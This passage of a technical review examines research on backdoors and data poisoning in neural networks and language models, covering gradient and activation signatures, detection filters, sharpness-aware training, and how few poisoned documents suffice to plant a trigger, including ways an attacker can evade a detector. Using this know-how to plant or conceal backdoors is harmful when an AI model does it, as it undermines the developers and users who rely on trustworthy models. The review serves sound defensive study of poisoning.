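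In other experiments, raising the poison fraction for a patch trigger from 1% to 50% changed the angle only from 78 to 80 degrees. We would expect this from the gradient account, since the fraction affects how much the poisoned samples contribute but not the direction of each one's gradient. When the attacker made the trigger work on images of one class only, the angle fell to between 47 and 50 degrees. The network then had to combine the trigger with the features of that class, which the clean task also uses. The angle also depended on network size. A network with four convolutional layers ended training at 60 degrees, although its attack success rate was 99%.

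### One triggered state among 64

Ma and colleagues compared individual gradients instead of averaging them. They took 64 states from a reinforcement-learning agent and computed the gradient of the loss on each with respect to the weights of the actor network, which chooses the agent's actions. They plotted the cosines between all pairs of gradients as a heat map. One of the 64 states carried the trigger, and the cosines between its gradient and those of the benign states were close to 0.

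This is evidence that the triggered state's gradient is separate from the benign ones, but a map with only one triggered state can't show whether the gradients of different triggered states are similar. At the 0.4% poisoning cap, a random batch of 64 would contain two or more triggered states only about 3% of the time, but an experimenter could add the trigger to more of the states.

A second heat map covers an agent that used spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value to limit the network's responses. The cosines between the triggered state and the benign ones now approached 1. If clean and poisoned gradients lie along the same line, splitting the batch gradient into a backdoor part and a perpendicular clean residual no longer separates the two tasks.

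Agents with spectral normalisation could still learn backdoors. When the attacker planted the backdoor in an already trained agent, spectral normalisation lowered attack success by an average of 11.78%. The heat maps show one typical case, so the gradients may not have aligned this closely in all of those agents. Still, a separate backdoor direction may arise only with some networks and training methods, and a backdoor may not need one.

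### Gradients before fine-tuning starts

In language models, gradients have been measured from the very beginning of training. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to remove poisoned samples from a dataset before anyone fine-tunes a model on it. They compute each sample's gradient for the model's output layer, the matrix that turns internal activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and measure how evenly that gradient spreads over different directions.

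Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by a singular value. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 largest singular values σⱼ, divide them by their sum to get shares pⱼ, and compute the normalised entropy

H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

The entropy H is 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. On Llama-2-7B, poisoned samples had higher entropy than clean ones. The filter found every poisoned sample for all four attacks on all four question-answering datasets. It flagged few clean samples on three of the datasets but many on WebQA, where the entropies of clean and poisoned samples overlapped more.

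Poisoned gradients are more spread out than clean ones, but this is compatible with a single backdoor direction because entropy measures the spread within one sample's gradient, while alignment compares the gradients of different samples. Suppose every poisoned sample had the same gradient matrix, with 16 equal singular values. Each would have an entropy of 1, and any two would have a cosine of 1. Clean samples could all have rank-one gradients, with an entropy of 0, and still be perpendicular to each other. The backdoor direction u_b is one direction in the space of all the weights, and it can have any rank when arranged as a matrix.

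Zhao and colleagues explain the higher entropy by the two jobs of a poisoned sample, which has to preserve the normal task and also teach the trigger. The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. For the output layer it is

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where, at each token position t, pₜ holds the predicted probabilities, eₜ marks the correct token and hₜ is the activation vector. Each token that the model has to predict adds one rank-one matrix. In all four attacks, the poisoned answer includes an extra phrase that tells the user to click on a malicious link. A longer answer adds more terms and can therefore give a more even spectrum, with or without a trigger.

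Two further results fit this explanation. Entropy separated poisoned from clean samples poorly in the model's first layer, which is closest to the trigger. The F1 score there was at most 54% even with the best threshold, compared with 99.9% in the output layer. This score combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter by padding the question and keeping part of the correct answer, but they left the malicious phrase intact, and the filter still caught every poisoned sample. Clean samples with equally long answers would be a useful control.

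Their comparison with an older filter, GraCeFul, is more relevant to alignment because GraCeFul transforms the per-sample gradients and groups samples with similar gradients. On FreebaseQA it separated poisoned from clean samples perfectly under all four attacks, and on the other three datasets it found between 88.5% and 100% of the poisoned samples. Poisoned samples can therefore have recognisably similar gradients before fine-tuning has taught the model anything about the backdoor.

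The similarity may come from the malicious phrase that the poisoned samples also share, rather than from the trigger. One of the attacks has no fixed trigger words and instead rewrites the whole input in the style of the Bible. GraCeFul grouped those samples about as well as the others, which suggests that the shared output was enough. Finding a group also doesn't prove that the data is poisoned, since GraCeFul discarded almost half of a version of WebQA that had no poisoned samples.

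*BackdoorBench* found that poisoned samples produce large gradients with consistent directions in image classifiers, but it also did not control for the samples' shared label. Both results support some agreement among the gradients of poisoned samples, but neither isolates the trigger's contribution or shows that a single direction accounts for most of each gradient.

### Directions in activations

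The evidence for a single direction is much stronger in the activations of trained models. This work goes back to spectral signatures, a method Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018 to find poisoned training samples. For each label, the method subtracts the mean from the activations of all samples with that label and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then flags the samples that lie furthest out along that direction. If a fraction ε of the samples have their activations shifted by a distance s in the same direction, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)s² to the variance along that direction. The method works when this added variance is large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation within the class.

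That often happens, but not always. When Zhang and colleagues tested spectral signatures against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found all the poisoned samples in five cases, some in five and none in four. SPECTRE, a later version with more robust statistics, found all the poisoned samples in one of those last four cases and 80% in two more of them. In those three models, the trigger evidently shifted the activations, but not along the direction of greatest variance. Most of these rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests that they were calculated from very few poisoned samples.

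Zhang and colleagues also claim that a hyperplane separates backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour. To support this, they selected the 3% of neurons most involved in processing poisoned samples, added noise to their inputs, and measured how well a linear regression predicted the change in their outputs. In a network poisoned with BadNets, the R² was 0.99 after ten epochs, compared with 0.46 in an unpoisoned network. The selected neurons therefore responded almost linearly, but a linear response can involve many directions.

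Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether one direction controls the backdoor. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. After finding the average activation shift r, scaled to length one, they removed it from every matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

After this, the model could no longer write anything along r. Across 33 trained models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The intervention clearly failed only against the Blended attack on CIFAR-100.

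The CIFAR-10 results suggest that r is not simply the direction for the target class, even though triggered images end up in that class. The edit reduced attack success from 97.6% to 0.3% but lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. If it had destroyed the model's ability to recognise the target class, which is one of ten, clean accuracy should have fallen by nearly 10 points.

Adding r to the activations of clean images worked less reliably. When Karayalçin and colleagues added it only at the position that collects information for the final prediction, 67.6% of images switched to the target class. When they used a separate shift for each position, 93.7% switched. A visible pattern such as the Blended picture looks different in each patch, and the early layers detect it with different features in different places. These features combine into one direction only in later layers.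 So even in a trained model, whether the backdoor has a single direction depends on the layer.

Several input patterns can also lead to the same activation direction. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative triggers by making small changes to an image's pixels to raise both the target class's score and the component of the activations along the backdoor's direction d. In convolutional networks, the alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance.

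Small pixel changes can fool most undefended networks even without a backdoor, so that success rate alone doesn't show that the new patterns use the backdoor. The search also optimizes for agreement with d, so that agreement isn't independent evidence. Abad and colleagues therefore also used PGD, an ordinary adversarial attack that optimizes only for the target class, and found that it could lead to the same region of activation space. But near the output, moving along d mainly raises the target class's score, so any successful attack on that class probably moves along d to some extent.

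Karayalçin and colleagues examined the same question layer by layer. For two subtle triggers, WaNet and BPP, adversarial changes that moved inputs into the target class resembled the backdoor direction from the middle layers. For the BadNets patch, the resemblance appeared only in the last layers, and they attribute most of it to adversarial and triggered inputs receiving the same prediction. Different patterns therefore seem to use the same internal direction for some backdoors, but probably not for all.

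As in the two-layer network, a strong activation direction makes gradients likely to align in the layers above it, but only once the direction exists. Fully trained transformers don't show when it formed. Two alternative triggers that converge on the same activations would also produce similar gradients in the upper layers but quite different ones in the first layer.

### Traces in the weights

The change in a model's weights during fine-tuning is the sum of all the training steps, so it is more closely related to u_b than activations are. However, it mixes early steps with late ones.

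Khilar measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. The token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes still have a rank correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

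With this correction, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar also trained some models on decoy phrases, which shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers, and counted it as a failure if the method picked a decoy.

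This fits the gradient account well on the input side. Every poisoned sample contains the trigger's tokens, so the parts of the gradients that act on those tokens can add up over training, while the other parts vary with the question. Because the poisoned samples in these models have no common answer, the trace can't come from a fixed output phrase, unlike the groups that GraCeFul finds. The trace also appears only after subtracting what clean fine-tunes have in common, as expected if the trigger contributes only a small part of the total weight change.

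But the method ranks tokens one at a time, so it doesn't test whether the trigger's effect on the weights lies along a single direction. The backdoor also works without the trace, since attack success stayed at 0.97 when it was removed. Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. The model seems to store the rule redundantly, so a direction that accumulates a lot of gradient during training may be unnecessary afterwards.

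Attackers can also steer training away from this trace. Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, which discouraged the weight changes that the method detects. At every penalty strength, the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy didn't change, but the method no longer ranked a trigger token first overall. The trigger still ranked first at some places in the network, so the penalty didn't remove every trace. Even so, the model learned an equally effective backdoor through different weight changes, so the direction that ordinary training takes is not the only one available.

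## Does the account correctly predict the effect of sharpness-aware training?

If poisoned gradients share a direction along which the loss curves steeply, a training method that responds to curvature, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), should change how well a model learns a backdoor. SAM is meant to end training in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Ma and colleagues argue that SAM strengthens backdoors, although one might expect it to weaken them, and they offer a theorem to explain why.

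### A step uphill before the step down

Ordinary training computes the gradient g at the current weights θ and moves to θ − ηg. SAM first goes a short distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It computes the gradient there, returns to θ and applies that gradient:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ + ρg/‖g‖).

For small ρ, the gradient at the uphill point is approximately

g + (ρ/‖g‖) Hg,

where H is the Hessian. If part of g lies along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, SAM multiplies that part by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖. It therefore takes longer steps in steeply curved directions than in flat ones, which makes it hard for training to settle in a narrow valley.

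### The theorem

Ma and colleagues keep their first two assumptions, that each triggered state has the gradient kᵢu_b and that the batch gradient is g = βu_b + r. Their third assumption is that u_b is an eigenvector of the batch's average Hessian H, with a positive eigenvalue λ_b, and that u_b·Hr = 0. The last condition is redundant because H is symmetric, so u_b·Hr equals λ_b u_b·r, which is zero because r is perpendicular to u_b.

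The theorem concerns a triggered state's influence, which is how much the step changes when that state gets slightly more weight in the batch. With extra weight ε, the batch gradient becomes g + εgᵢ. The ordinary step changes at a rate of −ηgᵢ with respect to ε, and its component along u_b changes at a rate of −ηkᵢ.

Under SAM, the extra weight also turns the uphill step. That step always has length ρ, so only the part of gᵢ perpendicular to g can turn it. The direction g/‖g‖ changes at the rate

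(1/‖g‖) (gᵢ − (g·gᵢ/‖g‖²) g).

Since gᵢ = kᵢu_b and g·gᵢ = βkᵢ, the part of this along u_b is

(kᵢ/‖g‖)(1 − β²/‖g‖²) = kᵢ‖r‖²/‖g‖³.

The Hessian multiplies this part by λ_b, and SAM multiplies it by ρ. Adding the result to the ordinary influence gives −ηkᵢ times

1 + ρλ_b‖r‖²/‖g‖³.

With β = 0.1, ‖r‖ = 1, ρ = 0.01 and λ_b = 50, the batch gradient has length 1.005 and the factor is about 1.49. Changing only the length of the clean residual gives:

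| ‖r‖ | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.49 |
| 0.14 | 2.92 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 |

The gain is small when r is very long and vanishes as r goes to zero. It peaks when the clean residual is √2 times as long as the backdoor part. If the curvature stays the same, SAM should therefore help the backdoor most after the clean gradient has shrunk considerably, not at the very start of training.

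### What the factor leaves out

SAM can make the update larger without increasing a poisoned sample's influence. When r is zero, g is 0.1u_b and the SAM gradient is (0.1 + 0.5)u_b, which is six times as long, but the factor in the theorem is 1. The uphill step already points along u_b, so giving a poisoned sample more weight can't change that step's direction.

The theorem also compares SAM with ordinary training only along u_b, although SAM lengthens the clean part of the step too. Suppose r lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100. In the example with ‖r‖ = 1, SAM then multiplies the clean part by about 2 and the backdoor part by about 1.5, so the backdoor part falls from 10% to 7.5% of the clean part's length. SAM increases the backdoor part relative to the clean part only if λ_b is larger than the curvature along r, which the theorem doesn't assume.

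The proof also omits a term. Giving a sample more weight changes the average Hessian as well as the gradient, which adds ρu_b·Hᵢg/‖g‖ to the sample's influence, where Hᵢ is the sample's Hessian. This term can be positive or negative, so the inequality needs a further condition on Hᵢ.

The linear classifier from the one-step example, where the attacker adds the trigger to inputs from the class at −μ and labels them +1, shows what can happen without the eigenvector assumption. Take ‖μ‖ = 1, noise of variance 1 in every direction, 1% poison and ρ = 0.1. At zero weights, SAM lengthens the two parts of the first step as follows:

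| Trigger strength α | Trigger part | Class part |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | +11% | +10% |
| 8 | +3% | +10% |

SAM shifts the balance towards the clean task when the trigger strength is below 14, the break-even point. Clean samples dominate the uphill step, so it makes the classifier worse at the clean task and pushes inputs containing −μ towards the label +1, which is the attacker's label for the poisoned samples. With a weak trigger, the poisoned samples' loss therefore falls at the uphill point, and their gradients shrink. The third assumption rules out this interaction between the two tasks.

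The theorem does not mention a trigger or a false label, so it applies equally to a rare natural feature whose gradients lie along one steeply curved direction. It also covers only a single update, whereas u_b, r and the curvature all change during training. Ma and colleagues used SAM with Adam, which rescales gradients and so would cancel the factor of 1.49 if SAM applied it to all the gradients of a weight.

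### SAM and poisoned agents

The experiments used nine reinforcement-learning tasks: four classic control problems such as CartPole, two physics tasks, and three simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah). Ma and colleagues defined 47 backdoors for these tasks and planted each with four attack methods and three random seeds, poisoning at most 0.4% of the data. They compared unmodified training with SAM and six other "plasticity interventions", which are supposed to help an agent keep learning.

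In one setting the attacker poisoned the agent while it learned its task from scratch. In the other, the attacker took a trained agent and poisoned it during further training. The average attack success rates were:

| Tasks | From scratch, without SAM | From scratch, with SAM | Trained agent, without SAM | Trained agent, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.698 | 0.697 | 0.736 | 0.684 |
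| Physics | 0.608 | 0.579 | 0.234 | 0.295 |
| Robotic | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.178 | 0.326 |

The rise in the average attack success rate from 0.178 to 0.326 is the main evidence that SAM strengthens backdoors. About three quarters of that rise comes from one attack, TrojDRL, whose success rate rose from 0.344 to 0.778. The average for the other three attacks went from 0.12 to 0.17, and one of them became slightly less successful. On classic control, SAM reduced the success of all four attacks on trained agents.

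In training from scratch, SAM made almost no difference. Even the small fall on the physics tasks is uncertain, because Ma and colleagues give the baseline as 0.608 in one table and 0.568 in another.

They found much the same with two other learning algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG, in two multi-agent games. For trained agents, SAM raised attack success in all four comparisons, for instance from 0.499 to 0.607 and from 0.011 to 0.212. When agents were trained from scratch, SAM never changed attack success by more than 0.03, but their scores on their normal task fell in every case. Ma and colleagues suggest that the backdoor formed so fast that it disrupted normal learning, but they don't report attack success during training, which would show whether it formed that fast.

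The support for the theorem, which they present as describing early training, therefore comes from agents that had already finished training. Their explanation is that an agent learning from scratch keeps reshaping its internal features, which weakens the effect of any intervention, whereas a trained agent has less room for a backdoor. The formula allows another explanation. A trained agent may have small clean gradients, and a short r gives a larger factor. The start of further training is also, in a sense, a minority-signal regime. But this doesn't explain why attacks on classic control got weaker, and we can infer little from it about networks that learn a trigger and a clean task together.

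These are also final success rates, so they don't show whether SAM made the agents learn a backdoor sooner.

SAM may help a trained agent learn anything new, not just backdoors. On the robotic tasks, the agent's score on the normal task also rose with SAM, from 0.745 to 0.814, where 1 is the target performance. Teaching a trained agent a rare but harmless rule, with and without SAM, would show whether the effect is specific to backdoors.

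Ma and colleagues also varied ρ for TrojDRL on trained agents in the physics tasks. Attack success was 0.184 without SAM, 0.305 at ρ = 0.01, 0.403 at 0.03 and 0.291 at 0.05. The factor in the theorem keeps growing with ρ, though the approximation behind it gets worse. The results are too noisy to be sure where the peak lies. In the same test, clipping large weights also raised attack success, to between 0.238 and 0.311, even though clipping involves no uphill step.

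Combining SAM with other interventions produced the strongest backdoors in trained robotic agents. With weight clipping and spectral normalisation added, the success rate was 0.418. In the heat map from the previous section, spectral normalisation made clean and triggered gradients point in almost the same direction. If it does so here, the backdoor gained most where the theorem's division into u_b and a perpendicular clean residual is least appropriate. On the physics tasks, the same combination had almost no effect (0.237, against 0.234 with no intervention).

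### Is the backdoor direction steep?

Ma and colleagues justify the third assumption by saying that backdoors create sharp, shortcut-like structures in the loss. To measure sharpness, they estimated the largest eigenvalue of each agent's Hessian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the dominant eigenvector. The range of estimates was 635% wider in poisoned agents than in normal ones.

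That measures how much sharpness fluctuates, and some of the estimates were negative. In one task they ran from about −25,800 to 36,400. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so a negative estimate means that the loss's strongest curvature is downward. The theorem requires λ_b to be positive. At λ_b = −50, the factor in the example would be 0.51, and SAM would roughly halve the poisoned state's influence. The estimates also don't show whether the dominant eigenvector is related to the poisoned gradients.

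There are more direct measurements for image classifiers, mostly from the end of training. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked the largest eigenvalue while training networks on CIFAR-10 with four different attacks. The poisoned networks ended up in sharper regions than a clean one. But the gap became prominent only after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and attack success had nearly levelled off, which is late for an account of early learning.

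Karim and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the network having to learn two data distributions, and support this with a theorem in which poisoned data raise an upper bound on curvature. A higher bound doesn't mean the curvature at the final weights is higher. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) also found a sharper loss in a backdoored network, but computed the Hessian only on clean training data, so the result doesn't show the curvature of the loss on poisoned samples.

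*BackdoorBench* measured the sharpness of the loss separately on clean and poisoned samples, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. For three attacks that use the same trigger in every image, including SIG, the loss was flatter on poisoned samples than on clean ones. For triggers that differ between images, the loss on poisoned samples could be very sharp. BadNets was an exception, since it uses a fixed patch but had a very sharp loss on poisoned samples. If consistent triggers produced steep directions, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

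We can't tell from these measurements what happens early in training, because fitting a sample flattens its loss. With logistic loss in a linear classifier, a sample's contribution to the Hessian is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of its label. This factor falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 99%. A direction could therefore be steep while the network is learning the trigger and nearly flat afterwards.

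*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) argues that even in linear models, poisoning shouldn't add an outlying eigenvalue to the Hessian of the weights. In linear regression, this Hessian is the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs, and its few large eigenvalues come mainly from the distances between class means. A small trigger on a small share of the samples barely moves those means. In logistic regression on MNIST, poisoning raised the weight Hessian's largest eigenvalue only marginally. It changed the Hessian with respect to the input pixels, which describes how the loss changes when the image changes, much more.

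If a fraction π of the training examples carry a trigger of strength α, they add about πα² to the average squared input along the trigger direction v. At π = 0.01, a trigger of strength 15 adds 2.25, while one of strength 2 adds 0.04. In a linear model, this is enough to expect some curvature along v, but the trigger must be strong or frequent for v to be the dominant eigenvector.

Once a network has learned a backdoor, its loss doesn't have to be sharp. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared networks poisoned through their training data with networks whose weights an attacker had edited directly. In every comparison, the largest eigenvalue was smaller for the edited network, by a factor of up to 77. *CLIBE* (2024), a method for detecting backdoors in language models, perturbs a model's weights and then measures the curvature. Perturbed backdoored models had a much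 flatter loss than perturbed benign ones. Ma and colleagues cite *CLIBE* for the claim that SAM finds the backdoor through sharp losses, but this measurement doesn't support that claim.

### SAM in image classifiers

Two experiments with image classifiers show that SAM can either strengthen or remove a backdoor, depending on the training data. In the first, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on poisoned images and measured how much adding the trigger to an image changed each neuron's activation (*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, 2024). SAM increased this change in the neurons that responded most to the trigger and could reduce it in those that responded little.

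Training with SAM made poisoned images easier to find. For the Blended attack with 5% poison, the spectral signatures method found 32.9% of the poisoned images after ordinary training and 90.6% after training with SAM. For BadNets, the figure rose from 70.8% to 86.0%.

The result comes from networks trained from scratch and agrees in direction with Ma and colleagues' theorem. But it concerns activations at the end of training, and a stronger response to the trigger does not necessarily mean a higher attack success rate or earlier learning. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for certain neurons in a two-layer ReLU network, a SAM update on a poisoned sample raises the neuron's input more than an ordinary update does. The proof uses only that sample and its label, so it would also hold for a clean image of the target class.

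SAM's longer steps might account for some of the effect. Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 without SAM, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increased attack success from 2.4% to 77.2%. A fair comparison would therefore also tune the learning rate of ordinary training.

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, which fine-tuned backdoored networks on clean images, using 5% of the original amount of data. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 95.7% before fine-tuning, 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5% after fine-tuning with a version of SAM that perturbs large weights more. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. When Karim and colleagues tested the same defence against 14 attacks, it lowered attack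 success by 94 percentage points on average, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the network already fits the clean images, so their gradients are tiny and the weights hardly move. At SAM's uphill point, the loss is higher and the gradients are larger. Zhu and colleagues found that these gradients were largest in the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and that these neurons' weights shrank. In the experiment with poisoned training data, SAM instead made the weights of backdoor neurons grow. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning on clean data, because there are no triggered samples whose influence could be amplified.

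## Does the account hold for language models?

The gradient argument started from a fixed pattern added to an image. A text trigger is instead a sequence of tokens, each of which enters the model as a learned vector called an embedding. The attacker chooses the words but can't increase their strength α. If a token occurred only in the trigger, its input embedding would usually get gradients only from poisoned documents, like the weight on a pixel that is dark in every clean image. Many triggers contain no such token. For example, the three Latin-looking words in the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues would normally be split into word pieces that also occur in clean text, so the model has to learn to detect the combination, which is all that is unique to the poison.

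A poisoned document also trains the model on hundreds of predictions, while a poisoned image has one label. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, 400 to 900 random tokens followed the trigger. These tokens differ between documents, so their contributions to the output layer's gradient should mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a shared component that makes fluent text less likely. The trigger probably matters only for predicting the first few random tokens. After that, the preceding gibberish is enough to predict more gibberish.

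Language models also tend to have useful features before they learn the backdoor. A model halfway through pretraining can already write German, so the poisoned examples only have to link a trigger to that ability, whereas a digit classifier with random weights has to learn both to recognize the trigger and to produce the response. Most of the language model experiments also use Adam, which can speed up the learning of rare signals.

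### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each combination of size and amount of text, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

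A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's continuations by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model at the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so 250 poisoned documents amounted to about one per billion tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, the rate was about one per 48 million. Yet the backdoor took effect after a similar number of poisoned documents in both, and with 500 poisoned documents the curves for all model sizes overlapped throughout training.

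This learning is efficient, but these runs fit poorly with the third part of the claim, that the model learns the backdoor early. If 100 documents are too few, a model given 250 probably can't learn the backdoor in the first 40% of its training, when it has seen only about 100 of them. By then the 13-billion-weight model has read about 100 billion tokens and learned a great deal of ordinary language.

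In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the text separate the two effects, though only over a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues covered a wider range by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% success at each of three dataset sizes in the same range.

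The position of the poisoned samples mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the Llama experiments, spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them all at the end worked with 100 samples but failed with 20, even though 20 could be enough at the beginning. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to where the rule was harder to learn, but they have no good explanation. When the poisoned samples came at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

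Pretraining looked different. Three versions of Pythia-6.9B, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of pretraining, were each trained on entirely poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three reached a high success rate after four batches, so more clean pretraining between these points made the backdoor neither easier nor harder to learn. Repeating the experiment with an untrained model would show how much the existing language features help.

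### Why the count might matter more than the share

As the corpus grows, the same 250 poisoned documents supply a smaller share of the average gradient, but the model also takes more steps. In the simple model of Kunstner and colleagues, the error on a problem with frequency π shrinks roughly as exp(−ηπt) after t steps of gradient descent. With a fixed batch size, πt is proportional to the number of poisoned samples seen so far. Doubling the corpus halves π and doubles t, so the error at the end of training stays the same. The same number of poisoned documents can therefore have the same effect even as their share shrinks, provided that clean steps don't undo it.

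The scaling law of Seddik and Seddik requires a fixed fraction because it describes weights that minimise the average loss. Training for a single pass through a large corpus can end long before the model learns a rare rule as fully as it would at that minimum.

Adam gives a similar result for any weight that only poisoned samples affect. Suppose such a weight gets a gradient from one poisoned batch, with a long run of clean batches before and after it. If Adam's two running averages decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.95 per step, a common choice for language models, the weight moves by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. With N well-separated poisoned batches whose gradients have the same sign, it moves by about 5.8N times the learning rate, however much clean text lies between them.

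If a weight gets gradients only from poisoned samples, a hundred of them in one batch would move it only about as far as one would. But most weights also get gradients from clean samples, which keep Adam's average of squared gradients high, so a single poisoned sample moves those weights much less.

If accumulation were the whole explanation, the number of samples needed would be inversely proportional to the learning rate. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo over a factor of 16, and the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, a factor of only 4.5. A higher learning rate did reduce the number needed, as expected, but less than proportionally.

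Training on clean text also undoes some of the learning. When a poisoned Pythia model was trained further on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, slowly enough for a backdoor to survive long clean stretches. With enough clean text between poisoned documents, forgetting could still outpace learning, so we can't expect the number of poisoned documents needed to stay constant at every dilution.

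### Clean samples as a contrast

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model needs clean samples to learn the trigger at all, whereas the clean samples discussed so far mainly competed with the poisoned ones. The researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if a copy of the same model wrote it.

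Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. With these lists added, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced German answers 0% of the time, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

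A small MNIST classifier showed a related effect. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they later put the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the network classified it as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. With 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 added to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. On digits from 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a 7, with or without the clean data. The added digits mainly taught the network to associate the label with the patch rather than with the combination of patch and digit.

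The gradients suggest why. When all the poisoned images came from one class, their average gradient pointed more towards the class mean than towards the trigger. Poisoned lists also share a task as well as the trigger name, and the task takes up most of the prompt. Clean lists with ordinary answers have gradients that oppose the shared task component but don't affect the trigger component. Clean samples can therefore turn the total gradient towards the trigger, an effect that is missed if they are treated as a perpendicular residual.

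Clarke and colleagues offer a ridge regression model, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, the strength of the trait on triggered prompts is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and c are the penalties on the task and trigger weights, expressed as numbers of samples. The illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. If q = 1 and there are 5,000 poisoned samples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.76 with 100,000 clean samples and 0.77 with a million.

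Once there is enough contrast, L depends only on the number of poisoned samples, which is a second possible explanation for the near-constant count. The penalty for using the trigger doesn't grow with the dataset, so a fixed number of poisoned samples can outweigh it, much as a fixed number could justify adding the trigger rule in the description-length calculation. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues also had plenty of contrast, because they paired every harmful request that had the trigger with one that lacked it and was refused.

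The regression model leaves out the optimiser and the batches, and both mattered. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never learned the trigger at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64. At 128, one of three runs reached 30%, and at 256, two reached 24%. Simple accumulation doesn't predict this, because the runs with small batches took more steps and gave each poisoned sample a larger share of its batch. But at a batch size of 16, a poisoned sample appeared only about once every 13 steps, so the clean steps in between may have undone its effect.

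With 1,500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues saw no such problem. The highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the number of clean lists rose to 400,000, at which point fewer than half the batches contained any poison. The count of poisoned lists seems to become reliable only some way above the minimum needed to learn the trigger.

Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German when trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but never with plain SGD. Both comparisons trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. In a different experiment, with outdated bird names as the poison, Qwen3-8B trained with SGD learned to imitate the nineteenth century but did not learn to limit this to Michael. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect which feature a model connects to the behaviour, as well as how fast it learns.

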